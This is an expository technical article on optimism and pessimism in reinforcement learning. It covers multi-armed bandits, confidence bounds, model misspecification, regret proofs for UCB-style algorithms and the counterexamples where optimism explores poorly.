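# Optimism and Pessimism under Model Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning

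## What choice does an uncertain learning agent face?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by acting and receiving numerical rewards, to collect as much reward as it can. The agent rarely has enough data to be certain what each action is worth, so it needs a way to judge actions it has seldom tried. Optimism means choosing the action whose highest plausible value is greatest, and pessimism means choosing the action whose lowest plausible value is greatest, so the two can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

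### Bandits, regret and suboptimality

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each of k arms gives a random reward, and the mean reward μ_i of arm i is fixed but unknown to the agent. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject back to a 1933 paper by Thompson, after whom Thompson sampling is named.

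Write μ* for the mean of the best arm. The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, the expected loss from pulling that arm once. Regret adds up these losses over all rounds:

Regret = Σ (μ* − μ_{a_t}), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where a_t is the arm that the agent pulls in round t. If the agent settles on a bad arm, its regret grows in proportion to T. If it learns, its regret grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

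Regret is the right measure when mistakes count while the agent is still learning. When only the final decision matters, the natural measure is suboptimality, or simple regret, which is the value that the final choice loses compared with the best one. With a gap of 0.05, choosing the worse arm once has a suboptimality of 0.05, while pulling it for 1,000 rounds adds 50 to the regret. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a treatment policy derived from hospital records. A hospital wants to know how good such a policy is before using it, so a low average loss over a long period of learning would not be much reassurance.

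### States, policies and values

Pulling an arm has no effect on later rounds, but most decisions affect what happens later. The standard model for such decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (a robot's position, say) and takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon.

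A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s until the end of the episode if the agent follows π. The function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. If the agent knew the transition probabilities and rewards, it could compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value. If it must estimate them, the problem is harder than in a bandit, because an error about one late state also distorts the agent's value estimates for every earlier state that leads there.

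A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state and a horizon of one. The definitions of regret and suboptimality carry over to the general case, with policies in place of arms and episodes in place of rounds.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that economists use "model" to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs and constraints, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean the transition probabilities and the reward function. Many algorithms estimate value functions directly, without a model in the second sense. An agent using one of these algorithms can still be uncertain or wrong about the world in the same ways.

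In online learning, the agent acts, sees the results, and can use them to decide what to try next. In offline learning, it receives a fixed log of someone else's decisions and, as Rawat stresses, cannot change the choices that produced it. How well it can learn a new policy then depends mainly on coverage, which is how well the log represents the situations that policy would meet and the actions it would take.

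### Confidence intervals and the α family of rules

Suppose the data contain n_i observations of arm i, with average μ̂_i. This average will differ from the true mean μ_i by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the average, computed by a procedure that produces a range containing the true mean in at least 95 percent of the datasets the agent might have received.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use an interval of the form

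μ̂_i ± β/√n_i, with β = √(2 log(k/δ)),

where δ sets the chance of failure that the agent will tolerate. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its mean, and it applies to noise with tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation one. The quantity β/√n_i is the confidence width. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as much data. An online agent needs a somewhat larger β, since its interval has to hold in every round and n_i itself depends on the rewards it has already seen.

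Xiao and colleagues then write a whole family of decision rules in one line. Choose the arm with the largest value of

μ̂_i + α/√n_i.

A positive α makes the rule optimistic by adding a bonus that is largest for the arms with the fewest observations. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic by turning that bonus into a penalty. With α = 0 the rule is greedy and picks the arm with the highest estimate, regardless of how many observations that estimate is based on.

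For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Arm A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials, and arm B has averaged 0.55 over only 4.

| Arm | Trials | Estimated mean | Lower value (α = −1) | Upper value (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The optimist compares 0.70 with 1.05 and picks B. The pessimist compares 0.50 with 0.05 and picks A. The greedy agent also picks A, but only narrowly, and an optimist with any α above 0.125 picks B. B's upper value is higher than any possible reward, but this doesn't matter because the rule uses only the order of the values. An α of 1 isn't extreme. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that a range of this width contains a given arm's true mean at least about 73 percent of the time.

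The data can't show whether the optimist or the pessimist is right. If B's true mean is 0.90, the pessimist loses 0.30 on every pull of A. If it is 0.20, the optimist loses 0.40 on every pull of B. But an optimist who can keep experimenting will find out. If B keeps averaging 0.55, its upper value drops below A's 0.70 at the 45th trial, and the agent goes back to A. With a fixed dataset, B's count stays at 4. This is roughly the theoretical case for optimism in agents that experiment and pessimism in agents with a fixed dataset. An agent that experiments will try the options it overestimates and collect data that correct its estimates, but with a fixed dataset, nothing will correct an overestimate before the agent acts on it.

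Greedy choice can fail badly online, even though it may look like a sensible compromise. Foster and Rakhlin describe one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries each arm once and then chooses greedily has a one in four chance of getting 0 from the better arm. If it does, it never tries that arm again and loses an average of 0.25 per round.

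The same idea extends beyond separate arms. The agent can keep every candidate function that fits the past data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. An action's upper value is then the highest prediction any of these candidates makes for it, and its lower value is the lowest. This works as intended only if the true function is one of the candidates.

### When the truth lies outside the model class

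An agent's model class is the set of models, or of value functions, that it can consider. In the plain bandit, the class contains every possible list of k means, so it must include the true one. Because the class is unrestricted, the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. A doctor who treated every combination of patient and drug as a separate arm would never see enough cases. Practical agents therefore generalise by assuming that values follow some pattern, such as a straight line or the output of a neural network, and using data about some actions to predict the values of others.

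Realizability is the assumption that the model class contains the truth. When this assumption fails, the misspecification level measures how far the truth is from the class. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) defines a class as having misspecification of at most ε if some member comes within ε of the truth at every action. The misspecification level is the smallest such ε.

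An agent's predictions can thus be wrong for two reasons, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) separates them in an identity that is now standard:

total error = estimation error + approximation error.

Estimation error is how far the agent's learned function falls short of the best function in its class, due to finite data. Approximation error is how far that best function falls short of the truth, due to the limits of the class. A richer class reduces approximation error but usually needs more data to keep estimation error down. For neural networks, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) adds optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the best fit.

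Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the agent sets a dial x anywhere between 0 and 1 and the expected reward is x², so the best setting is x = 1, with a value of 1. The agent's model class, however, contains only straight lines. The agent's observations are spread evenly over the dial, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and it fits a line to them by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. As *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains, least squares then estimates the best linear approximation to the curve. Here that is the line x − 1/6, whose height at x = 1 is about 0.83. The usual confidence interval formula gives the following typical results at x = 1.

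| Observations | 95 percent interval at x = 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 to 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 0.85 | 1.00 |

With 100 observations, the interval is still wide enough to contain the truth. By 400 it no longer is, and more data only make the agent more certain of the wrong number. The interval narrows around the best-fitting line because it accounts for estimation error but not approximation error.

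Neither a bonus nor a penalty corrects this. Suppose the agent with 10,000 observations can also choose a safe option worth exactly 0.90. The upper value at x = 1 is 0.85, so even the optimist chooses the safe option over x = 1, the best action available. In the middle of the dial, the line overestimates instead. At x = 0.5 it predicts 0.33, but the true value is 0.25. The lower end of the interval is about 0.32, so even the pessimist's value is too high.

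The misspecification level in this example is 0.125, the worst-case error of the line x − 1/8. The least-squares line minimizes the average squared error instead, so its worst-case error is larger, about 0.17 at the two ends of the dial. An agent might therefore fail to find the member of its class with the smallest worst-case error, even with unlimited data.

### Linear features

Much of the theory on wrong model classes concerns linear features. Each arm i has a feature vector a_i of d numbers, and the agent predicts the arm's reward as a weighted sum, ⟨a_i, θ⟩, using the same weights θ for all arms. The agent then has d weights to learn instead of a separate mean for each of the k arms, which is far fewer when there are a million arms and twenty features. According to Foster and Rakhlin, the features may come from knowledge of the subject or from the last hidden layer of a pretrained neural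 network.

A linear model is linear in its weights, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes, so its features can be curved functions of the inputs. If the agent with the dial used x² as a feature alongside x and a constant, its model class would contain the true function and its approximation error would be zero. However, it is hard to know in advance which features to include.

Confidence widths carry over too, but an arm's width now depends on how much data the agent has in the direction of that arm's feature vector, including data from other arms whose vectors point in similar directions. If every arm has its own feature, so that d = k, the problem reduces to the plain bandit and the width again shrinks like 1/√n_i.

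When the linear form is only approximately right, the true means satisfy

μ_i = ⟨a_i, θ⟩ + Δ̃_i, with |Δ̃_i| ≤ ε for every arm,

where Δ̃_i is the deviation from linearity that no choice of weights removes. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) sets the problem up in essentially this way. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give the rate at which least squares improves under fairly mild conditions. After n observations, its average squared prediction error is of order

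d/n + ε².

The estimation error, d/n, shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, but the approximation error, ε², does not depend on the amount of data. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, the two are about equal at 1,000 observations. At 100,000 observations, the estimation error is about a hundred times smaller than the approximation error.

This result is fairly reassuring, but it averages over actions that come from the same source as the data. An agent that looks for the action with the highest predicted value does not sample actions that way, and may well choose actions for which its predictions are worst.

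Anyone who builds such an agent therefore has to decide whether it should be optimistic, pessimistic or greedy about what it does not know. They also need to know what data and opportunities to experiment would justify that stance, and what happens to the agent when its model class does not contain the true environment.

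## Why does optimism work when the agent can keep experimenting?

An optimistic agent often overestimates the value of the action it picks. It still does well over many rounds, because its loss in any round is at most about twice its uncertainty about the action it plays, and playing that action reduces the uncertainty. The same argument works for separate arms, linear features and Markov decision processes.

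### From Lai and Robbins to upper confidence bounds

Herbert Robbins posed the bandit problem in its modern form in 1952 and gave a rule for two arms whose average loss per round shrinks to zero. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recount what followed. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved how slowly regret can grow at best. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms' means. In the long run, such a rule must pull each inferior arm i at least about

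log T / KL_i

times. KL_i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell arm i's rewards from the best arm's. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation one it equals Δ_i²/2, so the agent has to pull the arm about 2 log T/Δ_i² times.

The same paper introduced the upper confidence bound. Under Lai and Robbins's rule, the agent went through the arms in turn and compared each arm's upper value with the average reward of the leading arm. If the upper value was higher, the agent pulled that arm. Otherwise, it pulled the leader. In 1987, Lai simplified this to the rule people use today, in which the agent computes an upper value for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest. In his version, the agent had to know T in advance. Agrawal, and separately Katehakis and Robbins, removed that requirement in 1995. In 2002, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved a guarantee for any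 rewards between 0 and 1 that holds after any number of rounds, not just in the long run.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the optimism principle in a form that also applies to other problems. The agent considers all the environments consistent with its data, finds the most favourable one, and does what would be best there.

### Why a round costs at most twice the width

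Write w_i = β/√n_i for the confidence width of arm i, U_i = μ̂_i + w_i for its upper value and L_i = μ̂_i − w_i for its lower value. Assume that every interval contains the true mean. The agent plays arm a, which has the highest upper value, and the best arm has upper value U_*. Then:

1. μ* ≤ U_*, because the best arm's interval contains its mean.
2. U_* ≤ U_a, because the agent chose the arm with the highest upper value.
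3. U_a = L_a + 2w_a, by the definition of the width.
4. L_a ≤ μ_a, because arm a's interval contains its mean.

Putting these together gives

μ* − μ_a ≤ 2w_a.

An optimistic agent's loss is at most twice the width of the arm it has just played, so the bound doesn't include the best arm's width. A greedy agent's loss is at most w_* + w_a, where w_* is the best arm's width. That width may stay large forever, as in the earlier example where the agent stopped playing the better arm after one unlucky result.

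Foster and Rakhlin point out that in each round, either the optimistic choice is good and the agent loses little, or it is bad and its interval must have been wide. The agent can't make bad choices often, because each pull adds an observation and narrows the interval.

Arm B from the earlier example has a width of 0.5 after 4 trials. The inequality then allows a loss of up to 1.0 on the next pull, so it guarantees nothing. After 100 trials the width is 0.1, and the agent still picks B only if B is within 0.2 of the best arm.

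### How the widths add up

The total regret is at most twice the sum of the widths of the arms played. For one arm, the widths over n pulls are proportional to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

The sum is largest when the agent divides its T pulls equally among the k arms, and even then it is at most 2k√(T/k) = 2√(kT). Regret is therefore at most about 4β√(kT), plus a small amount from trying each arm once. Since β grows only like √(log T), the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

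The constants in this bound matter in practice. With ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, it allows an average loss of about 0.35 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.04 over a million.

Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since every algorithm has regret of order √(kT) on some problem. They also analyse ε-greedy, a simpler method in which the agent usually picks the arm with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. Its regret guarantee is of order k^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(kT), before constants and logarithms. Random exploration keeps pulling arms that the data have already ruled out.

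If the gaps are large, the optimist's regret is lower than √(kT). It pulls an inferior arm i only while 2w_i ≥ Δ_i. With the width w_i = √(2 log T/n_i), that allows at most about 8 log T/Δ_i² pulls, each of which adds Δ_i to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, one inferior arm therefore adds at most about 74/Δ_i.

| Gap | Most pulls of the arm | Most reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 295 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 7,368 | 737 |
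| 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 |

With a gap of 0.02, the agent may never tell the two arms apart, but each pull of the worse arm loses only 0.02 in expected reward. Regret is largest when the agent can only just detect the gap by the end, and gaps of this size produce the √T in the worst-case rate.

Summed over all inferior arms, the regret is of order Σ log T/Δ_i, the same growth rate as in Lai and Robbins's lower bound. The factor of 8 comes more from the short proof than from the rule. An inferior arm's average is usually close to its true mean, so the agent typically gives up on the arm once its width falls to about Δ_i, which takes only a quarter as many pulls as the proof allows. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, Ren and Zhang prove that each inferior arm adds at most about (2 log T + 4)/Δ_i to the regret once T is above roughly 100. The leading term, 2 log T/Δ_i, matches the lower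 bound exactly.

### Linear features

With a million arms and a million rounds, √(kT) equals T, so the bound for separate arms is useless. Linear features avoid this by sharing data between arms. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives the now-standard analysis, building on work by Auer and by Dani and colleagues.

The weight vectors θ that fit the data nearly as well as the least-squares estimate form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the agent has little data and short where it has plenty. The width of an arm with feature vector a is

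w(a) = R · u(a), with u(a) = √(aᵀV⁻¹a),

where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of a_s a_sᵀ over all past rounds s. V records how much data the agent has in each direction, and u(a) is large when a points somewhere unfamiliar. The factor R is of order √(d log T).

The inequality μ* − μ_a ≤ 2w_a holds as before, so it remains to add up the widths. When the agent plays an action with unfamiliarity u, the determinant of V grows by a factor of exactly 1 + u². But the determinant can't grow very much in total. If feature vectors have length at most one, it is at most (1 + T/d)^d after T rounds. Taking logarithms gives

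Σ u_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

This is called the elliptical potential lemma. With 20 features and a million rounds, the right-hand side is about 433, so u_t can exceed one half in at most about 1,700 rounds, however many arms there are. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the u_t by √(2dT log(1 + T/d)). Multiplying by 2R gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. In this example, d√T is 20,000.

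The sum of the interval widths grows slowly because the agent can be uncertain in only d independent directions. Playing an action with a wide interval adds data in a direction that had little, which narrows the interval of every action with a component in that direction.

The lemma remains a standard tool, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends it to agents that start with almost no information. Its bound can't be made much tighter. With a single feature, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs a sequence of actions whose widths add up to √(T log T/2). Each action is longer than the one before by just enough to keep its width from shrinking.

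Optimism can require a lot of computation, however. The agent can calculate every upper value when there are only a few arms. With continuous actions, finding the best combination of action and plausible weights is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all cases quickly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the computation by having the agent search again only when the determinant of V has doubled. The number of searches then grows like log T, and the regret bound hardly changes.

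### One proof for many algorithms

The argument depends very little on how the intervals are constructed. Krishnamurthy (2025) states this as a single theorem in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*. The theorem requires that, with high probability, each arm's estimate stays within its interval width of the true mean at every sample size up to T, and that this width shrinks roughly like √(log T/n_i) after n_i pulls. Regret of order Σ log T/Δ_i then follows without further use of probability. After enough pulls, an inferior arm's interval width is below a quarter of its gap Δ_i, and the agent could pull that arm again only if an interval had failed to contain the true mean.

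The proof as written has a small flaw. It assumes that valid intervals keep the best arm's average from being off by a quarter of the gap, but if the agent has rarely pulled that arm, the interval is wide and the average can be off by that much. The inequality above fixes this because it only requires the best arm's upper value to be above its true mean.

The theorem covers the basic upper confidence bound rule and versions that estimate how noisy each arm is, use linear features, or use Gaussian process models, which assume that similar arms have similar values. It also covers rewards with occasional extreme values, if the agent replaces the plain average with a more robust one. For a new algorithm of this kind, researchers therefore only need to show that its intervals are valid and shrink. Krishnamurthy excludes rewards chosen by an adversary, most problems in which the gaps change from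 round to round, and bounds such as √(kT) that hold regardless of the gaps.

### Optimistic value iteration

In a Markov decision process, the agent may need to plan several steps ahead to reach an unfamiliar state. If getting there takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, whereas an optimistic agent can plan the whole route.

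Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies it has observed. It then works backwards from the last step and computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average estimated value of the next state + bonus(s, a),

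where the bonus shrinks as the agent tries a in s more often. The value of a state is the highest Q among its actions, up to the most reward that the remaining steps could give. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Because values pass backwards, a bonus in a distant state raises the value of every state that leads there.

The computed values are never below the true ones, by induction backward from the last step. After the last step, both are zero. If the next step's computed values are at least as high as the true ones, their average is also at least as high when both are averaged with the same estimated probabilities. The bonus is large enough to cover the error in those probabilities, so this step's computed values are also at least as high as the true ones.

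The loss in an episode is therefore at most the computed value of the agent's policy minus its true value. This difference is roughly twice the sum of the bonuses over the episode. This sum depends only on the states and actions the agent visits, and each visit to a state and action raises their count and lowers their next bonus.

With S states, A actions and transition probabilities that may differ at each of the H steps, the agent must collect data on HSA separate combinations of step, state and action. A simple bonus based only on next-state values lying between 0 and H gives regret of order H²√(SAK) over K episodes. Azar and colleagues reduce this by a factor of √H with a bonus that depends on how much the next state's value varies. According to the textbook *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), this improved rate matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

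These guarantees are weak early on. For the simple bonus, *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) proves a bound with an extra term of about 7H²S²A times a squared logarithm. With 20 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 10 steps per episode (H), that term is more than a million even before multiplying by the squared logarithm. Since the agent can lose at most 10 per episode, the bound guarantees nothing for at least the first 100,000 episodes.

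Strict optimism can also add unnecessary regret. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) splits regret into a part caused by estimated values that are too low and a part caused by those that are too high. Earlier bonuses nearly always eliminated the first part, but they were larger than necessary and added logarithmic factors to the second. The paper's algorithm lets the logarithm in the bonus shrink as the count grows, as in Lai's 1987 rule. Some estimates then fall below the true values, but the shortfalls are small enough on average that regret is of order √(H³SAK) when K is large. This is the first algorithm to match the lower bound without extra logarithmic factors. Optimism can therefore be approximate when the shortfalls come from chance and shrink with more data.

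When there are too many states to count, the agent can fit values to d features by least squares and add the linear bonus. Steier reports that such an agent needs on the order of d³H⁴/η² episodes to find a policy within η of the best, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. This result requires rewards and transitions to be linear in the features, and Steier warns that features taken from an arbitrary neural network may not meet that condition.

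### What the argument needs

Optimism works only if the true values lie in or near the intervals. An interval that is too high for a bad arm does limited harm, because the agent plays the arm and learns its value. If the best arm's upper value is too low, the agent may never play it and collect the data that would correct the error. With separate arms, only bad luck can cause this underestimate, and a larger β makes it rarer. With features, a wrong model class can also cause it, and more data may not help.

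The agent also has to see the outcomes of its actions. An email filter that deletes a message doesn't normally find out whether the user wanted to keep it. If the filter is optimistic about deleting, then without that feedback the interval for deleting never narrows and the filter keeps deleting. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) cites problems of this kind as a well-known failure of optimism, and proves that optimism can be far from the best way to explore even in some linear bandits where the agent sees its rewards.

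Finally, the agent must be able to survive its mistakes and face the same choice many times. In the table above, an optimist could make 295 bad pulls of an arm with a gap of 0.5, which is acceptable when choosing advertisements but not when the arm is a harmful drug. If the agent makes the choice only once, it never uses what it learned from exploring. The analysis of UCBVI assumes that mistakes are survivable, since each episode starts afresh and can lose at most H. This assumption fails for a robot that can break itself in one episode and be unable to start the next.

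## When is optimism a poor way to explore even if the model class is right?

An optimistic agent pulls an arm only while that arm could still be the best. If the arms are unrelated, this is no disadvantage, because pulling a bad arm gives the agent information only about that arm. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan (2026) note in *Local Indices Are Not Enough* that in this case Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds both achieve the optimal logarithmic growth in regret.

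When arms share features, pulling one also gives the agent information about others, and the most informative arm may be one the agent already knows to be bad. An optimistic agent would never pull that arm, even though it may be useful in the same way as a medical test that does not itself help the patient but shows the doctor which treatment to give.

*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) describes an extreme case, inspired by earlier work of Amin and colleagues. One of 1,024 arms has a mean reward of 1, and the others have means 1/32 lower. Ten further arms each have a mean of 0 or 1/2, and these means encode the best arm's index in binary. An agent that knows this can pull the ten code arms until it can tell the zeros from the halves. An optimistic agent ignores them, since none can have a mean above 1/2, and tests the other 1,024 arms instead. Leaving out constant factors,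 the regret over T rounds is about 40 log T from reading the code and about 33,000 log T from testing the arms.

### The lower bound as an optimisation problem

Lattimore and Szepesvári derive the lowest possible regret for a linear bandit with finitely many arms and standard Gaussian noise. Like Lai and Robbins, they consider only agents whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true weights θ are.

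Suppose some other weights θ′ would make an inferior arm i slightly better than the arm that is really best. The agent must pull the best arm nearly always if θ is true, and only rarely if θ′ is true. Its data must therefore tell the two apart, with a chance of error not much above 1/T. This requires

½ Σ N_j ⟨a_j, θ − θ′⟩² ≥ log T, approximately,

where N_j is the expected number of pulls of arm j. A pull contributes a lot if θ and θ′ make very different predictions for that arm, even if the arm itself is bad under both.

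Write N_j = m_j log T. The cheapest way to rule out every such θ′ is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ m_j Δ_j,

subject to a_iᵀH⁻¹a_i ≤ Δ_i²/2 for every inferior arm i, where H = Σ m_j a_j a_jᵀ.

The left side of the constraint is essentially the squared unfamiliarity of arm i from the linear analysis above, so the agent must estimate each inferior arm's value accurately relative to its gap, and it can use data from any arm to do so. Pulling the best arm adds no regret because its gap is zero. If c is the minimum, regret is at least about c log T in the long run. When every arm has its own feature, c equals Σ 2/Δ_i, which gives Lai and Robbins's bound. Graves and Lai proved a version for general model classes in 1997.

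### Three arms that defeat an optimist

The counterexample has true weights θ = (1, 0) and the following arms.

| Arm | Features | Mean reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1 − τ, 8ατ) | 1 − τ | τ |

Here τ is small, and α sets the size of the optimist's confidence set, so that an arm's width is √(α log T) times its unfamiliarity. This α is unrelated to the α in the family of decision rules. With α = 2 and τ = 0.0001, arm 3 has the features (0.9999, 0.0016).

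Any good agent pulls arm 1 so often that it soon knows the first weight is very close to 1. Arm 3 is worth 0.9999 + 0.0016θ₂, where θ₂ is the second weight. That is more than 1 only if θ₂ is above 1/16, so the agent has to find out whether it is. Pulling arm 2 measures θ₂ directly. Telling a mean of 0 from a mean of 1/16 takes about 2 log T/(1/16)² = 512 log T pulls, and each pull adds 1 to the regret. The optimal regret is therefore 512 log T, or 128α² log T in general.

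The optimist stops pulling arm 2 much sooner. After N pulls, the width of arm 2 is at most √(α log T/N). Since its true mean is 0, its upper value is at most twice that. Arm 1's upper value is at least 1, so the optimist drops arm 2 once

2√(α log T/N) ≤ 1, that is, after N = 4α log T pulls.

With α = 2, this is 8 log T pulls. The agent then knows θ₂ to within 1/2, which is enough to rule out arm 2 but not arm 3.

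The optimist has to learn the rest from arm 3. A pull of arm 3 loses only 0.0001, but it measures 0.0016θ₂ with the same amount of noise. Matching the information from one pull of arm 2 takes 1/0.0016², or about 390,000 pulls, which together lose about 39. The optimist still needs as much information as 504 log T pulls of arm 2 would give, and getting it from arm 3 loses about 19,700 log T, 38 times the optimal loss. As τ shrinks, the optimist's loss grows like 1/τ while the optimal loss stays the same, so the ratio grows without bound.

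If arm 2 did not exist, the optimum would be 2/τ, or 20,000 log T, so the optimistic algorithm gains almost nothing from having arm 2. Tighter confidence intervals would not help, because the algorithm would then stop pulling arm 2 even earlier.

Thompson sampling fails for nearly the same reason. It draws weights at random from a bell curve around its estimate and pulls arm 2 only if the second weight is larger than the first, which is close to 1. After on the order of α log T pulls, the curve for θ₂ is so narrow that this almost never happens.

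### Tracking the optimal allocation

One remedy is to solve the optimisation problem and pull each arm as often as the solution requires, but the agent can only approximate this because the solution depends on the true gaps, which it doesn't know. Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm first pulls each of d arms about √(log T) times, choosing arms whose features together span every direction. It then solves the problem with its estimated gaps and pulls arms until their counts match the solution. If its estimates later move more than chance would explain, it discards the data and runs an ordinary upper confidence bound rule. Its regret approaches c log T, but Lattimore and Szepesvári call the strategy "extraordinarily naive".

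Solving the problem can itself be hard when the arms are related in more complicated ways. *Multimodal Bandits* (2025) gives the first tractable method for arms whose values have several peaks, and shows that searching only near the current best arm is suboptimal in this setting.

An agent that trusts its best-fitting model can also get stuck. Jun and Zhang show how with three hypotheses about five arms.

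| Hypothesis | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | **1.00** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.98 | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0.97 | 0.97 | **0.98** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose f₃ is true, but f₂ fits the early data best. The agent then acts as if f₂ were true and pulls arm 4, the arm that rules out f₁. However, f₂ and f₃ predict the same value for arm 4, so the agent can keep pulling it forever without discovering that f₂ is false. Most tracking algorithms avoid this by forcing the agent to sample every arm occasionally, but with a very large number of arms, even this light sampling takes many pulls.

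### Using a pessimistic hypothesis to choose experiments

Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP ("crush optimism with pessimism"), needs no forced sampling. It keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the data well enough. If they all have the same best arm, it pulls that arm. Otherwise it sets aside the arm that is best under the most optimistic hypothesis, finds the remaining hypothesis whose best arm has the lowest value, and pulls the arms that would be informative if this hypothesis were true.

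In the table, the pessimistic hypothesis is f₃, and its informative arm is arm 5. If f₃ is true, arm 5 averages 0.25 and the agent rejects f₁ and f₂. If not, arm 5 averages 0 and the agent rejects f₃. The pessimistic hypothesis is then f₂, and the agent pulls arm 4 to decide between f₁ and f₂.

This works because of an asymmetry between hypotheses. Suppose the agent pulls the arm that is best under hypothesis f. If another hypothesis predicts the same value for that arm but has a different best arm, it must assign that other arm a higher value. An allocation designed for f therefore tests f against hypotheses with higher optimal values. If the agent starts with the hypothesis whose optimal value is lowest, the test either confirms or eliminates it.

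CROP uses the pessimistic hypothesis only to decide what to test. Its choice of actions is not pessimistic, since it deliberately pulls arms that it predicts will give low rewards.

CROP's regret is within a constant factor of the optimum in the long run, and in some problems its total regret stays finite. If f₁ is true, for example, the other two hypotheses predict less than 1 for arm 1, so pulling the best arm is enough to reject them. CROP also needs extra steps when the hypotheses agree on the best arm and its value but disagree on which arms are informative. These steps add a term of order log log T to the regret, and Jun and Zhang prove that such a term is unavoidable in some problems. The main restriction is that their analysis assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

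### Information-directed sampling

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, puts a price on information in every round. The primer *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) describes it as minimising the ratio between the expected loss in the next step and the expected gain in information. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, use the squared loss. In each exploration round, their agent picks the probabilities of its actions to minimise

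(estimated expected loss)² / (expected information gain).

Information-directed sampling never needs to randomize between more than two actions, usually the greedy one and an informative one. If the greedy action might lose 0.01 and provides no information, while the informative action loses 1, it chooses the informative action about 1 percent of the time. This probability falls as the agent becomes more certain that the greedy action is best.

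The ratio also determines which informative action to use. In the three-arm example, the regret per unit of information is 1 for arm 2 and about 39 for arm 3, so once the agent is fairly sure that arm 1 is best, it explores with arm 2.

Kirschner and colleagues prove that regret approaches c log T exactly and is always at most order d√T log T, which matches the best known bound for optimistic algorithms. The second guarantee relies on optimism. Their measure of information includes a confidence width, which keeps the ratio for the optimist's action at 2 or less. The agent minimises this ratio, so its own ratio can't be higher.

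They also simulated a milder version of the counterexample, which they trace to a 2014 paper by Soare and colleagues. With τ = 0.01 and a million rounds, information-directed sampling reached the optimal growth rate at around 100,000 rounds and clearly beat an optimistic algorithm. On randomly drawn sets of six arms, the two did about equally well, which suggests that optimism's large loss in the counterexample is not typical.

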